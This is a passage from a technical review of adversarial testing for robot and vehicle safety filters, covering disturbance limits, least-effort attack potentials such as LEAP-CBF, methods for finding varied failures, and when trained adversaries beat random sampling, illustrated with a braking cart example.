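The robust version of the cart's filter allows for a push of up to 1 m/s² and, at 6 m/s, starts full braking 6.5 m from the wall. A crash under a push within that bound means that an assumption is false or the program has a bug. For example, if the program checks the distance only ten times a second, the cart covers 0.6 m between checks, so braking may start as late as 5.9 m from the wall. Under the full push the cart needs 6 m to stop, so it then hits the wall at about 0.8 m/s. Ordinary test drives would miss this fault, because without a push the cart stops with 1.4 m to spare.

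Letting the adversary push harder than 1 m/s² shows how the system degrades once the assumption fails. In the table, the adversary pushes at its limit from the moment the brakes come on.

| Limit on the push (m/s²) | Simple filter, braking from 5 m | Robust filter, braking from 6.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | just reaches the wall | stops 1.5 m short |
| 1 | hits at 2.4 m/s | stops 0.5 m short |
| 1.5 | hits at 3.3 m/s | hits at 1.9 m/s |
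| 2 | hits at 4.0 m/s | hits at 3.2 m/s |
| 3 | hits at 5.1 m/s | hits at 4.8 m/s |

The robust filter looks excellent when the adversary is limited to 1 m/s² but almost useless at 3 m/s², so an engineer who tests at only one limit will miss the difference.

Some barrier methods guarantee a limit on how far safety can degrade under disturbance, a property called *input-to-state safety*. In *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018), the machine may leave the safe set, but h(x) stays at or above −γ(δ), where δ is the size of the largest disturbance and γ is an increasing function with γ(0) = 0. *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2021) requires the enlarged set to grow steadily with δ and to shrink to the original set when the disturbance vanishes. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State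 Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) applies the same idea to humanoids.

A tester can check such a guarantee by training adversaries at several limits and comparing the lowest h each one reaches with −γ(δ). The guarantee rules out crashes only if the enlarged set does not overlap the failure set, so designers leave a buffer, such as the cart's half metre.

### Size, effort, timing and likelihood

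The simplest limit caps the size of the disturbance at each moment. *Robust Value Iteration for Continuous Control Tasks* (2021) derives the adversary's best disturbance under such a limit. This disturbance is "bang-bang", meaning that it is always at full strength and only its direction changes. The cart's adversary behaves this way when it pushes at 1 m/s² until impact.

The smallest limit that still allows a crash is 0.4 m/s² for the cart with the simple filter. *Quantifying the Safety of Trajectories using Peak-Minimizing Control* (Miller and Sznaier, 2023) calculates this kind of limit for a system with two state variables and no filter. It compares two trajectories that pass the unsafe set at the same distance, about 0.25. A disturbance of size 0.316 is enough to make one of them crash, while the other needs 0.622, so trajectories that pass equally close to the unsafe set can differ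 by about a factor of two in how much disturbance they withstand.

These two figures come from attacks that a numerical optimiser found, and a better attack might need less disturbance. They are therefore only upper bounds on the least disturbance needed, as a trained adversary's figures would be. Miller and Sznaier also computed lower bounds of 0.302 and 0.527, below which no attack can succeed. The least disturbance is thus between 0.302 and 0.316 for one trajectory and between 0.527 and 0.622 for the other. These ranges don't overlap, so the first trajectory needs less disturbance than the second.

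An effort budget limits the total over an episode. If w is the push, the adversary has spent

Aₜ = ∫ ℓ(w) dt

by time t, where ℓ(w) is |w| for *absolute effort* or w²/2 for *half-squared effort*. The table prices the three attacks from the AST example that only just bring the cart to the wall.

| Attack on the cart | Largest push (m/s²) | Absolute effort | Half-squared effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant push for 1.67 seconds | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
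| Early burst for 0.37 seconds | 1 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Push that fades to zero over 1.6 seconds | 0.6 | 0.49 | 0.10 |

Whether the burst or the constant push takes less effort depends on how effort is measured. A limit of 0.4 units of absolute effort allows the burst but not the constant push, while a limit of 0.15 units of half-squared effort does the reverse. For the cart, absolute effort is the speed that the pushes add, which suits shoves and collisions. Squaring makes hard pushes count disproportionately, so it suits disturbances that are usually weak.

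An adversary with an effort budget can't learn when to save effort unless it observes how much it has left. Engineers often avoid this complication by subtracting a penalty for effort from the reward instead. Raising the penalty reduces the adversary's effort, much as a smaller budget would.

Another option is to limit how often or how long the adversary may act. *Sharpening the Spear* (2025), which attacks self-driving policies that have no safety filter, caps the number of steps per episode in which the adversary may interfere, so the adversary must learn when to act. To keep the cart from stopping in time, a 1 m/s² burst has to last 0.37 seconds if it starts when braking begins, and 0.67 seconds if it starts half a second later. If it starts more than about 0.63 seconds after braking begins, the cart stops in time however long the burst lasts. An adversary that may push for only 0.4 seconds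 must therefore start within a tenth of a second of the start of braking.

Timing affects walking robots in a similar way. *Reduced-Order Model Guided Contact-Implicit Model Predictive Control for Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) tested controllers that had no safety filter by pushing a simulated humanoid at random points in its stride. The random timing blurred the boundary between pushes that did and did not cause a fall, because the same push can be harder to withstand at one moment than another.

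A likelihood limit excludes disturbances that are too improbable under a model of normal conditions. AST's reward penalizes improbable disturbances, but a tester can also set a minimum probability for the whole run. If the disturbances are independent and follow a bell curve, that minimum is equivalent to a limit on the sum of their squared sizes.

A limit on the likelihood of each separate push is much weaker. With a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s², a push of 0.4 m/s² or more towards the wall is unremarkable, occurring in about 9% of steps. But the constant attack requires about 17 such steps in a row, which has a probability of less than one in 10¹⁷. Without a trustworthy model of the disturbances, a designer can fit the limits to recorded data, as Seo and Bajcsy did for their world model.

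### The least effort that causes a failure

LEAP-CBF, a filter by So and colleagues, is built around an effort budget. LEAP stands for "least-effort adversarial potential". The potential J(x) is the smallest total effort a disturbance needs to drive the system from state x into the failure set while a fixed fallback policy is in control. J is zero inside the failure set and infinite where no disturbance can cause a failure.

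For the cart, the fallback policy is full braking. If the push may be as hard as the adversary likes, the cheapest attack in absolute effort is a single kick at the start, when the cart is fastest. A kick that adds speed k raises the stopping distance to (v + k)²/8, and setting this equal to d gives

J = √(8d) − v

At 5 m and 6 m/s, J is about 0.32 m/s. The simple filter always starts braking with half a metre to spare, but that half metre protects against much smaller kicks at high speed. The filter withstands a kick of 0.83 m/s when the cart travels at 2 m/s, 0.32 m/s at 6 m/s and only 0.10 m/s at 20 m/s. Measuring the margin by distance would make all three situations look equally safe.

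The designer chooses a budget D. In the switching version of the filter, the task policy keeps control while J is above D, and the fallback policy takes over otherwise. A proof by So and colleagues shows that if J starts at D or higher, no disturbance that spends less than D in total can cause a failure. If a failure did occur, there would be a last moment before it when J equalled D. The fallback policy would have been in control from then on, so by the definition of J the disturbance would have spent at least D after that moment, contradicting the assumption that it spends less than D in total.

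They also prove that J − D is a valid barrier for the undisturbed system. A disturbance can always stay at zero without using any effort, so J cannot fall while the fallback policy runs undisturbed. The fallback command therefore always satisfies the barrier condition, and a quadratic program can use J − D to intervene more smoothly. One version still switches to the fallback policy when J reaches D or the program has no solution. Another maintains J ≥ D − Aₜ without switching, but it has to measure Aₜ, the effort already used. As Aₜ rises, this version lets the machine come closer to failure, which is dangerous if the real budget is larger than D.

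### Training LEAP, and what the training cannot guarantee

Nobody can compute J exactly for a complicated robot, so So and colleagues approximate it by training two policies in turn:

1. They freeze the fallback policy and train an adversary to cause a failure with as little effort as possible. Its critic learns to predict the effort still needed.
2. They freeze the critic and train the fallback policy in runs without disturbances. The fallback policy learns to keep the lowest predicted effort along each run as high as possible.
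3. After one or more rounds, they train the adversary again against the final fallback policy and refine its critic.

A single round was enough in all the experiments. The adversary samples its pushes from a learned distribution, because an adversary penalized for every push might otherwise learn to do nothing before it had found a failure. The refinement step uses two classifiers. One detects states where the fallback policy fails without any push, and these get a value of zero. The other detects states from which the trained adversary never causes a failure, and these get a large fixed value in place of infinity.

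According to So and colleagues, the proofs cover only the exact J, not the learned one. As with other learned disturbances, a weak adversary makes the filter unsafe, here because it overestimates J when it misses the attack that takes the least effort. If the adversary finds no attack at all, the state gets the highest available value.

The simulations compared LEAP-CBF with a learned filter that ignores disturbances, an ISAACS-style learned robust filter, and hand-designed barriers. Each method ran for 200 episodes at every combination of 20 thresholds and two gains.

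- **Steering noise.** A car at constant speed had to pass an obstacle while its steering wandered. Among settings that were safe in at least 95% of episodes, LEAP-CBF reached the goal fastest as the noise grew.
- **A crowd.** A robot with a top speed of 0.6 m/s had to travel 12 m among five others that moved at 0.9 m/s and sometimes received a brief push towards it. LEAP-CBF gave the best combinations of safety and completion. The robust filter collided too often when it assumed small disturbances and made too little progress when it assumed large ones.
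- **Slow actuators.** Six robots swapped places while their motors lagged behind the commands. LEAP-CBF did best, although it had not trained with any lag. The robust filter kept up at moderate lag and then got much worse.

In the hardware test, a Go2 robot had 30 seconds to visit four points while a small drone kept turning towards it at random. LEAP-CBF again performed best on safety and distance to the final point, followed by the robust filter.

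In all these tests, the disturbances came from noise, lag or fixed rules, not from an adversary trained against the finished filter. The tests are good evidence that LEAP-CBF copes with ordinary disturbances it did not train on, but they don't show the least effort needed to defeat it. Training a least-effort adversary against the whole filtered system would measure that effort in the same units as D. If the adversary caused a failure with effort below D from a state that the filter rated at D or higher, the learned value for that state would be wrong.

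### Persistent worst cases and prices on effort

Most robust filters, including the Q-CBF of Oh and colleagues, assume that the worst disturbance in a fixed set may continue indefinitely. This assumption works poorly for short, strong pushes. Suppose a gust can push the cart at 5 m/s² for 0.08 seconds. No filter can guard against a constant push of 5 m/s², because it would overpower the brakes. But the gust uses only 0.4 units of absolute effort (5 × 0.08), and a LEAP filter with a budget of 0.5 handles it by braking from 5.3 m.

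A budget works poorly for long, weak disturbances. A breeze of 0.05 m/s² uses up the same 0.5 units in ten seconds, though it would hardly affect the cart. This problem affects the switching version of LEAP-CBF less than the theorem suggests, because the proof includes only the effort used since the fallback policy last took over.

In *From Space to Time*, Tonkens, Yip and colleagues (2025) handle wind that varies from place to place by limiting how quickly the disturbance can change. They point out that assuming the maximum wind everywhere may be very conservative if strong wind occurs in only a few places. Their drone measures the current wind, and the filter allows for it to worsen at a fixed rate, which is at most the greatest change per metre multiplied by the drone's top speed. An adversary that tests this filter within its assumptions must obey the same rate limit, so it can't produce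 a sudden gust.

Krstic (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Safety Filters*, sets a price on the disturbance's energy instead of a bound or a budget. The filter and the disturbance play a game whose payoff, in a simple case, is

2βh(final) + ∫ [ l − R‖u − r‖² + (β/λ)w² ] dt

Here r is the requested command, u is the command after filtering, and l is a term that depends on the state. The filter maximises the payoff, which rises with h and falls by a penalty R when the filter changes the command. The disturbance minimises the payoff by lowering h, but the energy it uses adds to the payoff. A larger λ reduces the amount added for a given energy.

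The method is "inverse" because Krstic starts with a filter that already works and finds the penalties for which a stronger version is optimal over the whole run, rather than solving the game for given penalties. The stronger version multiplies every correction by β, which must be at least 2. Suppose a machine is 1 m from a boundary and its controller requests 3 m/s towards it. A standard quadratic program might cut the speed to 1 m/s, a correction of 2 m/s. Doubling the correction to 4 m/s makes the machine back away at 1 m/s.

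The worst disturbance in this game pushes in proportion to its current effect on h. For the cart, that effect is v/4, so the push fades as the cart slows down, as it does in the attack with the least squared effort. Krstic also proves bounds on the damage. In one example, once the effect of the starting point has died away, the violation is at most a quarter of the square of the largest disturbance. An adversary could test the resulting predictions that a disturbance of 1 pushes the system at most 0.25 beyond the boundary and a disturbance of 2 pushes it at most 1 beyond.

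However, these results assume that the filter can issue a command of any size, and the cart's braking force is limited. Training a tester on the game's payoff could also fail, because in the quadratic-program version the penalty for disturbing is infinite while the machine is safe. The worst disturbance therefore does nothing until something else has caused a violation.

### Whether a harder push is a harder test

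Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2022) show in *On the Comparability and Optimal Aggressiveness of the Adversarial Scenario-based Safety Testing* that two common measures of an adversary's aggressiveness, how hard it pushes and how many failures it causes, can both mislead. They tested controllers without a safety filter by pushing a simulated Cassie, a two-legged robot. In one situation, while slowing down at 0.2 m/s, the robot withstood repeated sideways pushes of 20 N but fell under pushes of 10 N.

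One proposal is to compare adversaries by the set of starting states from which the robot survives each one. An adversary is more aggressive than another only if its set lies strictly inside the other's, so that surviving the harsher test from a given state implies surviving the milder one. Since nobody can test every state, a set is accepted if enough random runs in a row stay inside it. It takes 917 such runs to be 99.99% confident that at most 1% of starts lead out of the set.

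By this standard, many adversaries cannot be ranked against each other. Weng and colleagues tested driving software with five kinds of lead car. The one with a learned policy caused the most collisions. But from some starting conditions, it changed lanes and braked too early to cause a crash, while a scripted lead car did cause one.

The Cassie result concerns pushes of a fixed size. If 20 N is instead the maximum, the adversary can still choose 10 N, so a best response never does less damage when the limit rises. A trained adversary may do less, because training doesn't always find the best response. If a tester trains one adversary for each limit and the failure rate drops at a higher limit, either training at that limit missed a stronger attack or the difference is chance. The tester can rerun the adversaries from the lower limits at every higher one and keep the worst result, which takes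 little extra work.

### Failure rate against budget

A plot of failure rate against the adversary's budget would show where a filtered system starts to fail and how quickly failures increase after that. Published tests provide parts of such a curve, mostly for random or fixed pushes on robots without a filter.

*Variable Stiffness for Robust Locomotion through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) pushed a simulated legged robot with forces of 50 to 300 N for a tenth of a second. Its controllers had trained with pushes of up to 150 N. The controller that did best up to 150 N was not the best above it, so the limit on push force can determine which controller ranks first.

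Summaries can hide this kind of crossing. *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025) varied a force on a two-legged robot from −30 to 30 N in steps of 5 N, then averaged the time to a fall across these forces. Within a ten-second window, a basic policy lasted 4.77 seconds on average, one with a better model of the legs lasted 8.48 seconds, and one that had also trained with an adversary lasted 9.71 seconds. The averages don't show the force at which each policy begins to fall. *ADP* (2026) comes closer to showing such a limit, because it gave a humanoid sudden changes of speed between 1.5 and 4.5 m/s and reported a threshold.

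*SafeMind* (2026) reports results for a four-legged robot with barrier-based protection at only one push force, 50 N. The robot survived all 200 episodes, so with 95% confidence fewer than about 1.5% of such pushes cause a failure. This result doesn't show how often the robot would fail at 60 N.

Better attacks may also need a higher limit to show their advantage. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared three methods of altering the observations of robots that had no safety filter. All three caused higher failure rates as the permitted size of the alterations increased, and the best method's lead was largest at the higher limits.

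Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting Self-Triggered Control*, trained new adversaries at each of seven penalties on effort, which makes their experiment the closest to a full curve. Their adversary interrupts the commands to a simulated machine, which then keeps applying the last command it received. They tested a standard controller and three learned ones on each of three machines. The learned controllers ran with a filter that switches to a backup controller. An interruption also blocks the filter's corrections, so the filter's guarantees don't cover it.

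Even with the highest penalty for interrupting, the learned adversary crashed every controller in every episode, so the useful measurement is how much interruption it needed per crash. Against the standard controller of a simulated drone, it needed 0.76 seconds on average. A simple rule that interrupts whenever this would make the next moment worse needed 2.07 seconds and crashed the drone in only 58% of episodes. But against two of the filtered drone controllers, interrupting at regular intervals took about 0.6 seconds per crash, while the learned adversary needed 1.07 and 1.24 seconds.

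The learned adversary had therefore used more than 60% more effort than it needed in those two cases. Haroon and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the effort needed for a simplified, linear model of each machine. For the drone, the bound is five blocked steps, or 0.2 seconds, so even against the standard controller, the least effort needed could be anywhere from about a quarter of what the adversary used to the full amount.

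## Finding different failures instead of the same one

Kuutti and colleagues trained a lead car that caused 11,227 collisions with one controller. They attributed these collisions to a single weakness, which was that the controller accelerated whenever the gap exceeded two seconds. One collision would have been enough to reveal this. Many violations can result from the same fault, and ordinary training makes this likely.

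### Why training settles on one attack

Suppose an adversary can use two attacks. The first crashes the system in 60% of episodes and the second in 50%. If the adversary uses the first with probability p, its expected reward is 0.6p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.1p, which is highest at p = 1. The best adversary therefore never uses the second attack, even if that attack exposes a different fault.

Training rarely preserves two equally good attacks either. If one succeeds more often in an early batch, the update makes the adversary use it more, and the adversary gets better at it with practice. The form of the policy can also favour a single attack. An adversary that draws its pushes from a bell curve has a single most likely push in each state, so if a drone is vulnerable to gusts from both the left and the right, the curve has to centre on one of them. *Trajectory First* (2025) notes that most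 reinforcement-learning methods assume a single peak and produce a single policy.

Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, measured the effect at the games company Electronic Arts. They trained an agent 20 times, from different random seeds, to control a forward in an ice hockey game and score against the computer-controlled goalie. Nine runs ended with a snap shot from the left and eleven with a backhand from the right. The goalie had no safety filter and, as far as the papers show, neither did the controllers in the other studies of repeated failures.

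Searches that don't use neural networks can also keep finding the same failure. Corso and colleagues ran AST with tree search on two cars approaching a crosswalk, and in all 25 failures it returned, a pedestrian came too close to a stopped car.

### What counts as a different failure

One way to count distinct failures is to group the recorded trajectories. In *The Pursuit of Diversity*, Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025) record the machine's position at every step of a failing run, pad the shorter runs with zeros and compress the result to fewer numbers. The k-means algorithm then sorts the runs into k clusters, and each cluster counts as one distinct failure.

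How methods compare can depend on k, the number of clusters, so *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for every k from 2 to 40. In one comparison on a driving simulator, several rival methods covered more clusters than the paper's own method when k was small, but fewer when k was large.

Another way to count distinct failures is to divide a space of situations or behaviours into cells and count the cells that contain a failure. The result depends on the size of the cells. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compared its tester, CureFuzz, with an earlier one, MDPFuzz, on a simulated self-driving car. With each dimension divided into 5 bins, CureFuzz's crashes filled 10 cells and MDPFuzz's filled 9. With 100 bins, they filled 89 and 30. In a game where three agents must avoid each other, 100 bins gave almost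 every crash its own cell, so the number of "distinct" crashes was nearly the same as the total number of crashes.

An engineer can also classify failures by which of the safety filter's assumptions failed to hold. A simulator can log whether the disturbance stayed within its bound, whether the filter's optimisation had a solution, and how far the filter's state estimate and model were from the true state and dynamics. If several assumptions failed, the engineer can replay the run with one of them restored, for example by giving the filter the true state, and see whether the failure still occurs.

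This can separate failures that look alike. The cart with a heavy load hits the wall at 1 m/s, and the cart whose range finder reads 0.6 m too far hits it at about 0.9 m/s. Clustering would probably merge them because their trajectories are nearly the same, but the first needs a better model and the second a better sensor. Clustering may also split failures that have the same cause, such as those from left and right gusts, into two groups.

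The choice of count can reverse a comparison. The numbers in this tally are invented, and both testers have the same simulation budget.

| Assumption that broke | Violations, tester A | Violations, tester B |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate state estimate | 120 | 14 |
| Correct model | 0 | 7 |
| Solvable optimisation | 0 | 3 |
| **All violations** | **120** | **24** |
| **Distinct failures** | **1** | **3** |

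Tester A finds five times as many violations, but fixing everything it found would still leave two known types of failure in the system.

Bartlett and colleagues extended INDAGO, a tool that searches for scenarios that a learned classifier predicts will fail. Their extension, INDAGO-Nexus, also looks for scenarios that differ from those it has already chosen. Over 50 runs on a simulated parking controller, INDAGO found a median of 14.5 failures in 5 clusters, while INDAGO-Nexus found fewer failures (10) but more clusters (7). On a humanoid, both found a median of only one cluster. Both tools use evolutionary search, not a trained adversary.

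### Changing the reward after each failure

The most direct remedy is to pay more for a failure that differs from earlier ones. Corso and colleagues cut each trajectory into n segments and compute the centre of each. If the centres of two runs are a₁, …, aₙ and b₁, …, bₙ, the dissimilarity of the runs is

D = (1/n) Σ ‖aᵢ − bᵢ‖

If two failures each have four segments, and the centres of matching segments lie 0, 1, 2 and 5 m apart, D is the average of those distances, 2 m. The ordinary AST reward for reaching a failure is 0. In the new version, it is a constant times the average D between the new failure and the best ones found so far. The other reward terms are unchanged.

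The test scenario is a crosswalk where two cars drive at 11.1 and 12.5 m/s towards two pedestrians. Both cars follow a standard driver model. A failure is any approach closer than half a metre. The search ran for the same number of iterations with each of the two rewards.

| Type of failure | Ordinary AST reward | With dissimilarity |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian comes too close to a car | 25 | 15 |
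| Car comes too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Car comes too close to the other car | 0 | 6 |

The ten new failures are the useful ones, because they point to late braking and following too closely. But this is one small comparison on one scenario, and more than half of the failures the search found were still of the old type.

The adversary may repeat failures partly because its reward averages the distances to earlier ones. Suppose there are three known failures, two at position 0 and one at position 10. Repeating the one at 10 gives distances of 10, 10 and 0, an average of 6.7. A new failure at position 5 averages 5, so the adversary earns more for the repeat. If the reward used the distance to the nearest known failure instead, the adversary would earn 0 for the repeat and 5 for the new failure.

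Fuchs and colleagues use a simpler rule. After each training run, they record the agent's usual shot type and position, then train a new agent that gets no reward for the same type of shot within 2 metres of that position. Ten rounds produced ten different ways to score, including the two that ordinary training kept finding. When they first showed results to the game's developers, six of the strategies matched exploits human testers had found.

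How well the rule works depends on how well it describes an attack. One agent shot from either of two places depending on where it started, and about a third of its shots fell outside the excluded circle, so later agents could still earn rewards for the same shots. The agents also learned to score without shooting, which the first version of the software did not record. Someone testing a filtered system could instead exclude failures according to which assumption was broken, so that the adversary could not earn rewards for small variations on one cause.

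### Keeping an archive of varied failures

Quality-diversity search looks for many good solutions that behave differently. Its best-known algorithm, MAP-Elites, works like this when the solutions are test scenarios:

1. Divide a space of behaviours into cells. For a spacecraft landing, the axes might be where it first touches the ground and how fast it is falling.
2. Run some random scenarios and put each in the cell that matches what the controller did.
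3. Pick a stored scenario, alter it slightly and run it.
4. Store the new scenario if its cell is empty or if the controller did worse than in the scenario already there. Then return to step 3.

In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) compared this algorithm and Novelty Search with two baselines, random testing and MDPFuzz. Novelty Search ignores how badly the controller did and looks only for unfamiliar behaviour. MDPFuzz alters earlier scenarios and favours those that lead to unfamiliar sequences of states. Each method had 5,000 tests, repeated with ten seeds, on learned controllers for a lunar lander, a two-legged walker and a taxi on a grid.

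On the lander, MAP-Elites found failures in 189% more cells than random testing, and Novelty Search in 138% more. But they also found up to 206% and 152% more failures, respectively, so the average failure was no more likely to be a new kind. On the walker and the taxi, neither method clearly covered more failing cells than random testing.

A second measure gave a conflicting result: the lander's final positions in failed runs were up to 30% less spread out than under random testing. Mazouni and colleagues suggest that the lander first touched down in many different places and then often hit the same edge of the terrain. These runs count as many different failures if the fault lies in the landing, but as one if it lies in what the controller does afterwards.

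A search that uses an archive can also get stuck. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* ran MAP-Elites on controllers that fail in fewer than 1% of random tests. Once MAP-Elites had found a failure, it concentrated on altering that one. On the pole-balancing task, it found many failures but missed a whole region near one end of the track, and running more tests did little to help.

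Seeding a search with known failures can also lead it to find the same ones again. In the driving simulator, one genetic search by Xu and colleagues started from failures in the controller's training log. It found 36.8 failures on average, but 33 were exact copies of logged ones, and the rest covered 1.1 clusters. When they instead used the same predictor to score a fresh pool of random scenarios and ran the 50 it rated most likely to fail, they found an average of 12.2 new failures in 4.8 clusters.

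### Curiosity

A curiosity bonus rewards a search when it reaches unfamiliar states, whether or not they lead to a failure. CureFuzz measures unfamiliarity with two neural networks. The first has fixed random weights, and the second is trained to predict the first one's output on every state the search visits. The second network's error is small on states similar to those it has trained on, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar state.

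CureFuzz is a fuzzer, a program that repeatedly alters inputs and runs them, so it has no adversary that acts during an episode. It chooses which scenario to alter next by adding scores for how badly the controller did, how unfamiliar the states were, and how much a tiny change to the start altered the outcome. He et al. ran it five times on each of five systems, for 12 hours each time. The table gives results for four of these systems and counts cells using 10 bins per dimension. G-Model, the third tester, uses a generative model to propose scenarios.

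| System | Crashes: CureFuzz, MDPFuzz, G-Model | Cells: CureFuzz, MDPFuzz, G-Model |
|---|---|---|
| Driving, reinforcement learning | 295, 120, 158 | 30, 18, 12 |
| Driving, imitation | 181, 86, 113 | 28, 14, 13 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 268, 183, 138 | 14, 9, 6 |
| Three cooperating agents | 85, 52, 185 | 85, 52, 156 |

CureFuzz did best on the first three. As with the archives, much of its lead in variety comes from finding more crashes. The aircraft system resembles a safety filter in purpose, but it was itself the controller under test. Even CureFuzz averaged about 20 crashes per cell there. On the cooperating agents, G-Model filled the most cells, but its crashes bunched near the edge of the playing area, while CureFuzz's were more spread out.

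Trained adversaries can use curiosity too. In *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023) add one of four bonuses to the adversary's reward: for visiting states evenly, for leaving regions that its earlier versions explored, for luring the tested controller into risky states, or for behaving differently from its past policies. They tested this in the game where Gleave and colleagues' blocker won by lying on the ground. With the bonus for leaving explored regions, the blocker learned to intercept the runner instead, which is a different attack on the same policy.

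Late in training, an adversary that rarely sees a failure may keep exploring to earn the bonus instead of trying to cause failures. Zheng and colleagues reduce this problem by adjusting the bonus's weight during training so that causing failures remains the main goal. They also found that a defence that resisted adversaries trained with one type of bonus could fail against those trained with another, which is a reason to try several.

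### Critical states and extra seeds

Most of a run is uneventful, so a tester can save states in which danger is close and start new episodes there. If the saved states include a skid, a blocked sensor and a crowded junction, the adversary has to learn an attack for each. The moments when a safety filter first intervenes are easy to log and make natural starting points. A crash from a saved state is incomplete evidence until the tester shows that the system can reach that state from an ordinary starting state.

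It is hard to decide which states are critical. Under one definition, a state is critical when the tested controller estimates that its best action there is much better than its average one. Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, point out that this mislabels both safe and dangerous situations. A car boxed in by traffic at a safe distance has only one good action, so its state counts as critical even though it is in no danger. When a crash is certain, all actions are equally bad, so the state doesn't count as critical.

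Researchers asked people to label states as dangerous or not, trained a classifier on the labels, and used it in the reward for adaptive stress testing (AST), not to choose starting points. The less certain the classifier is about a state, the more the reward relies on a simple distance measure. In tests of a learned highway driver, the median share of a failing run that broke Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules was 32%, up from 21% with the distance measure alone. The runs also varied more in how much of their length people judged dangerous. These results show more dangerous driving before the crash, but they don't show that the method found more kinds of fault.

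Training several adversaries from different seeds needs no new method, and the runs can go in parallel. It works badly when most runs end in the same few attacks, as the 20 hockey runs did. If a third attack appears in only one run in 20 on average, 20 runs have a 36% chance of missing it. Changing the opponent may help more than changing the seed. The most damaging adversary against Nguyen and colleagues' critic filter had trained against a different filter.

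### What variety costs

Simulations used to look for new kinds of failure can't be used to make a known one worse or more likely. In the hockey experiment, one ordinary training run took between 16 minutes and two and a half hours, and ten rounds with exclusions took 14 hours. Later rounds also find fewer successful strategies. Fuchs and colleagues continued one search for 30 rounds, which took 48 hours. Each of the first ten rounds produced a strategy that scored in more than 10% of attempts, but the last eleven rounds produced only three such strategies.

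A less obvious drawback of a dissimilarity reward is that the search may return a bizarre failure instead of a plausible one that resembles a failure it has already found. This can happen when the reward is large enough to outweigh AST's penalty for unlikely disturbances. Corso and colleagues leave the size of the reward to the user.

Whether to search for varied failures depends on what the engineer will do next. If the goal is to refute a filter's guarantee, one violation within its assumptions is enough, and variety adds nothing. If the goal is to estimate the least effort that defeats the filter, it makes sense to spend most of the search improving the best attack, although a search that starts from only one kind of attack may miss another kind that needs less effort. Variety is most useful before a redesign, because if the adversary repeats one attack, the engineer has to fix that fault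 and retrain before seeing the next. The second phase of Koren and Kochenderfer's method can then search for a likelier version of each distinct failure, though each one needs a separate training run.

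## Learned adversaries compared with random sampling

Training an adversary uses simulated episodes that an engineer could instead run with random disturbances. Random sampling needs no reward function or training, and its results can be used directly to estimate the probability of failure. A learned adversary is worth the extra work only if it finds failures that random sampling misses, or finds failures in fewer total episodes.

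### What a clean random test proves

If random episodes fail independently with probability p, the chance that N of them all miss the failure is

(1 − p)ᴺ ≈ e^(−pN)

If a failure occurs with probability p in each episode, the chance of not having seen it is still 37% after 1/p episodes, 14% after 2/p and 5% after 3/p. An engineer who wants a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 100,000 episodes therefore has to simulate about 300,000.

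By the same formula, if p were above 3/N, N episodes would contain at least one failure with a probability of at least 95%. After N episodes without a failure, the engineer can therefore state with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/N, which is 1% for 300 episodes. This bound holds only if the disturbances in the field come from the same distribution as those in the test. If real gusts last longer than simulated ones, the failure rate in the field could be much higher.

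An adversarial search that finds no failures does not give a statistical bound on the failure rate, as random sampling can. The adversary changes as it learns, so its episodes are not independent draws from a fixed distribution, and it may have settled on an ineffective strategy early on. The engineer can freeze the trained adversary and run it N more times, but if no failures occur, the result bounds only the failure rate under that adversary.

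### When training pays for itself

Suppose a random tester pushes the cart with an acceleration drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 m/s² and redrawn every tenth of a second. The pushes mostly cancel out, so the shift in the cart's stopping point has a standard deviation of only about 0.2 m. A crash requires a shift of at least 0.5 m, which happens in about one episode in 150. The first crash therefore takes 150 episodes on average, and a 95% chance of at least one crash takes about 450.

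Now suppose a learned adversary trains for T episodes and then causes a crash in a fraction q of its episodes. Collecting m crashes takes it T + m/q episodes, compared with m/p for the random tester, so learning is cheaper if

T < m(1/p − 1/q)

With T = 2,000 and an adversary that always succeeds, training takes fewer episodes than random sampling only if the engineer wants at least 14 crashes, all of which would show the same weakness. If random pushes caused a crash only once in 100,000 episodes, finding a single crash would justify almost 100,000 episodes of training, provided the adversary could learn from its reward. The formula ignores crashes found during training, so it slightly favours random sampling.

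A learned adversary is more useful when the engineer wants to know how bad the worst case is. Random testing of Nguyen and colleagues' gameplay filter would have found a violation after six to nine runs on average, but only an adversary trained against that filter showed that the safe rate could drop to 3%.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

- Both testers need the same simulation budget, and it has to include training and tuning. Counting episodes suits slow simulators, where the simulation is most of the cost. Counting hours also charges each method for its own computation.
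- Both need the same disturbance set and the same starting states.
- Each method needs several runs from different random seeds, because one lucky training run can decide the result.
- The engineer should choose the measure in advance and apply the same definition of a failure to both testers.
- The random tester deserves some tuning too.

The last condition is easy to neglect, but the cart example shows how much it can matter. These three random testers use no information about the cart, and all stay within the limit of 1 m/s².

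| Random tester | Episodes that end in a crash |
|---|---|
| New push of any size every 0.1 seconds | 0.7% |
| New push every 0.1 seconds, always at full strength | about 8% |
| One push of any size, held for the whole episode | 30% |

A learned adversary could cause 40 times as many crashes as the tester in the top row and still cause no more than a tester that holds a single random push. Compared with that simpler tester, the adversary would have to cause more than 850 crashes before it saved as many episodes as the 2,000 used to train it.

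As far as the papers show, none of the comparisons below involved a controller behind a safety filter. Two of the tested systems, both for aircraft, serve a purpose similar to that of a safety filter.

### Aircraft encounters

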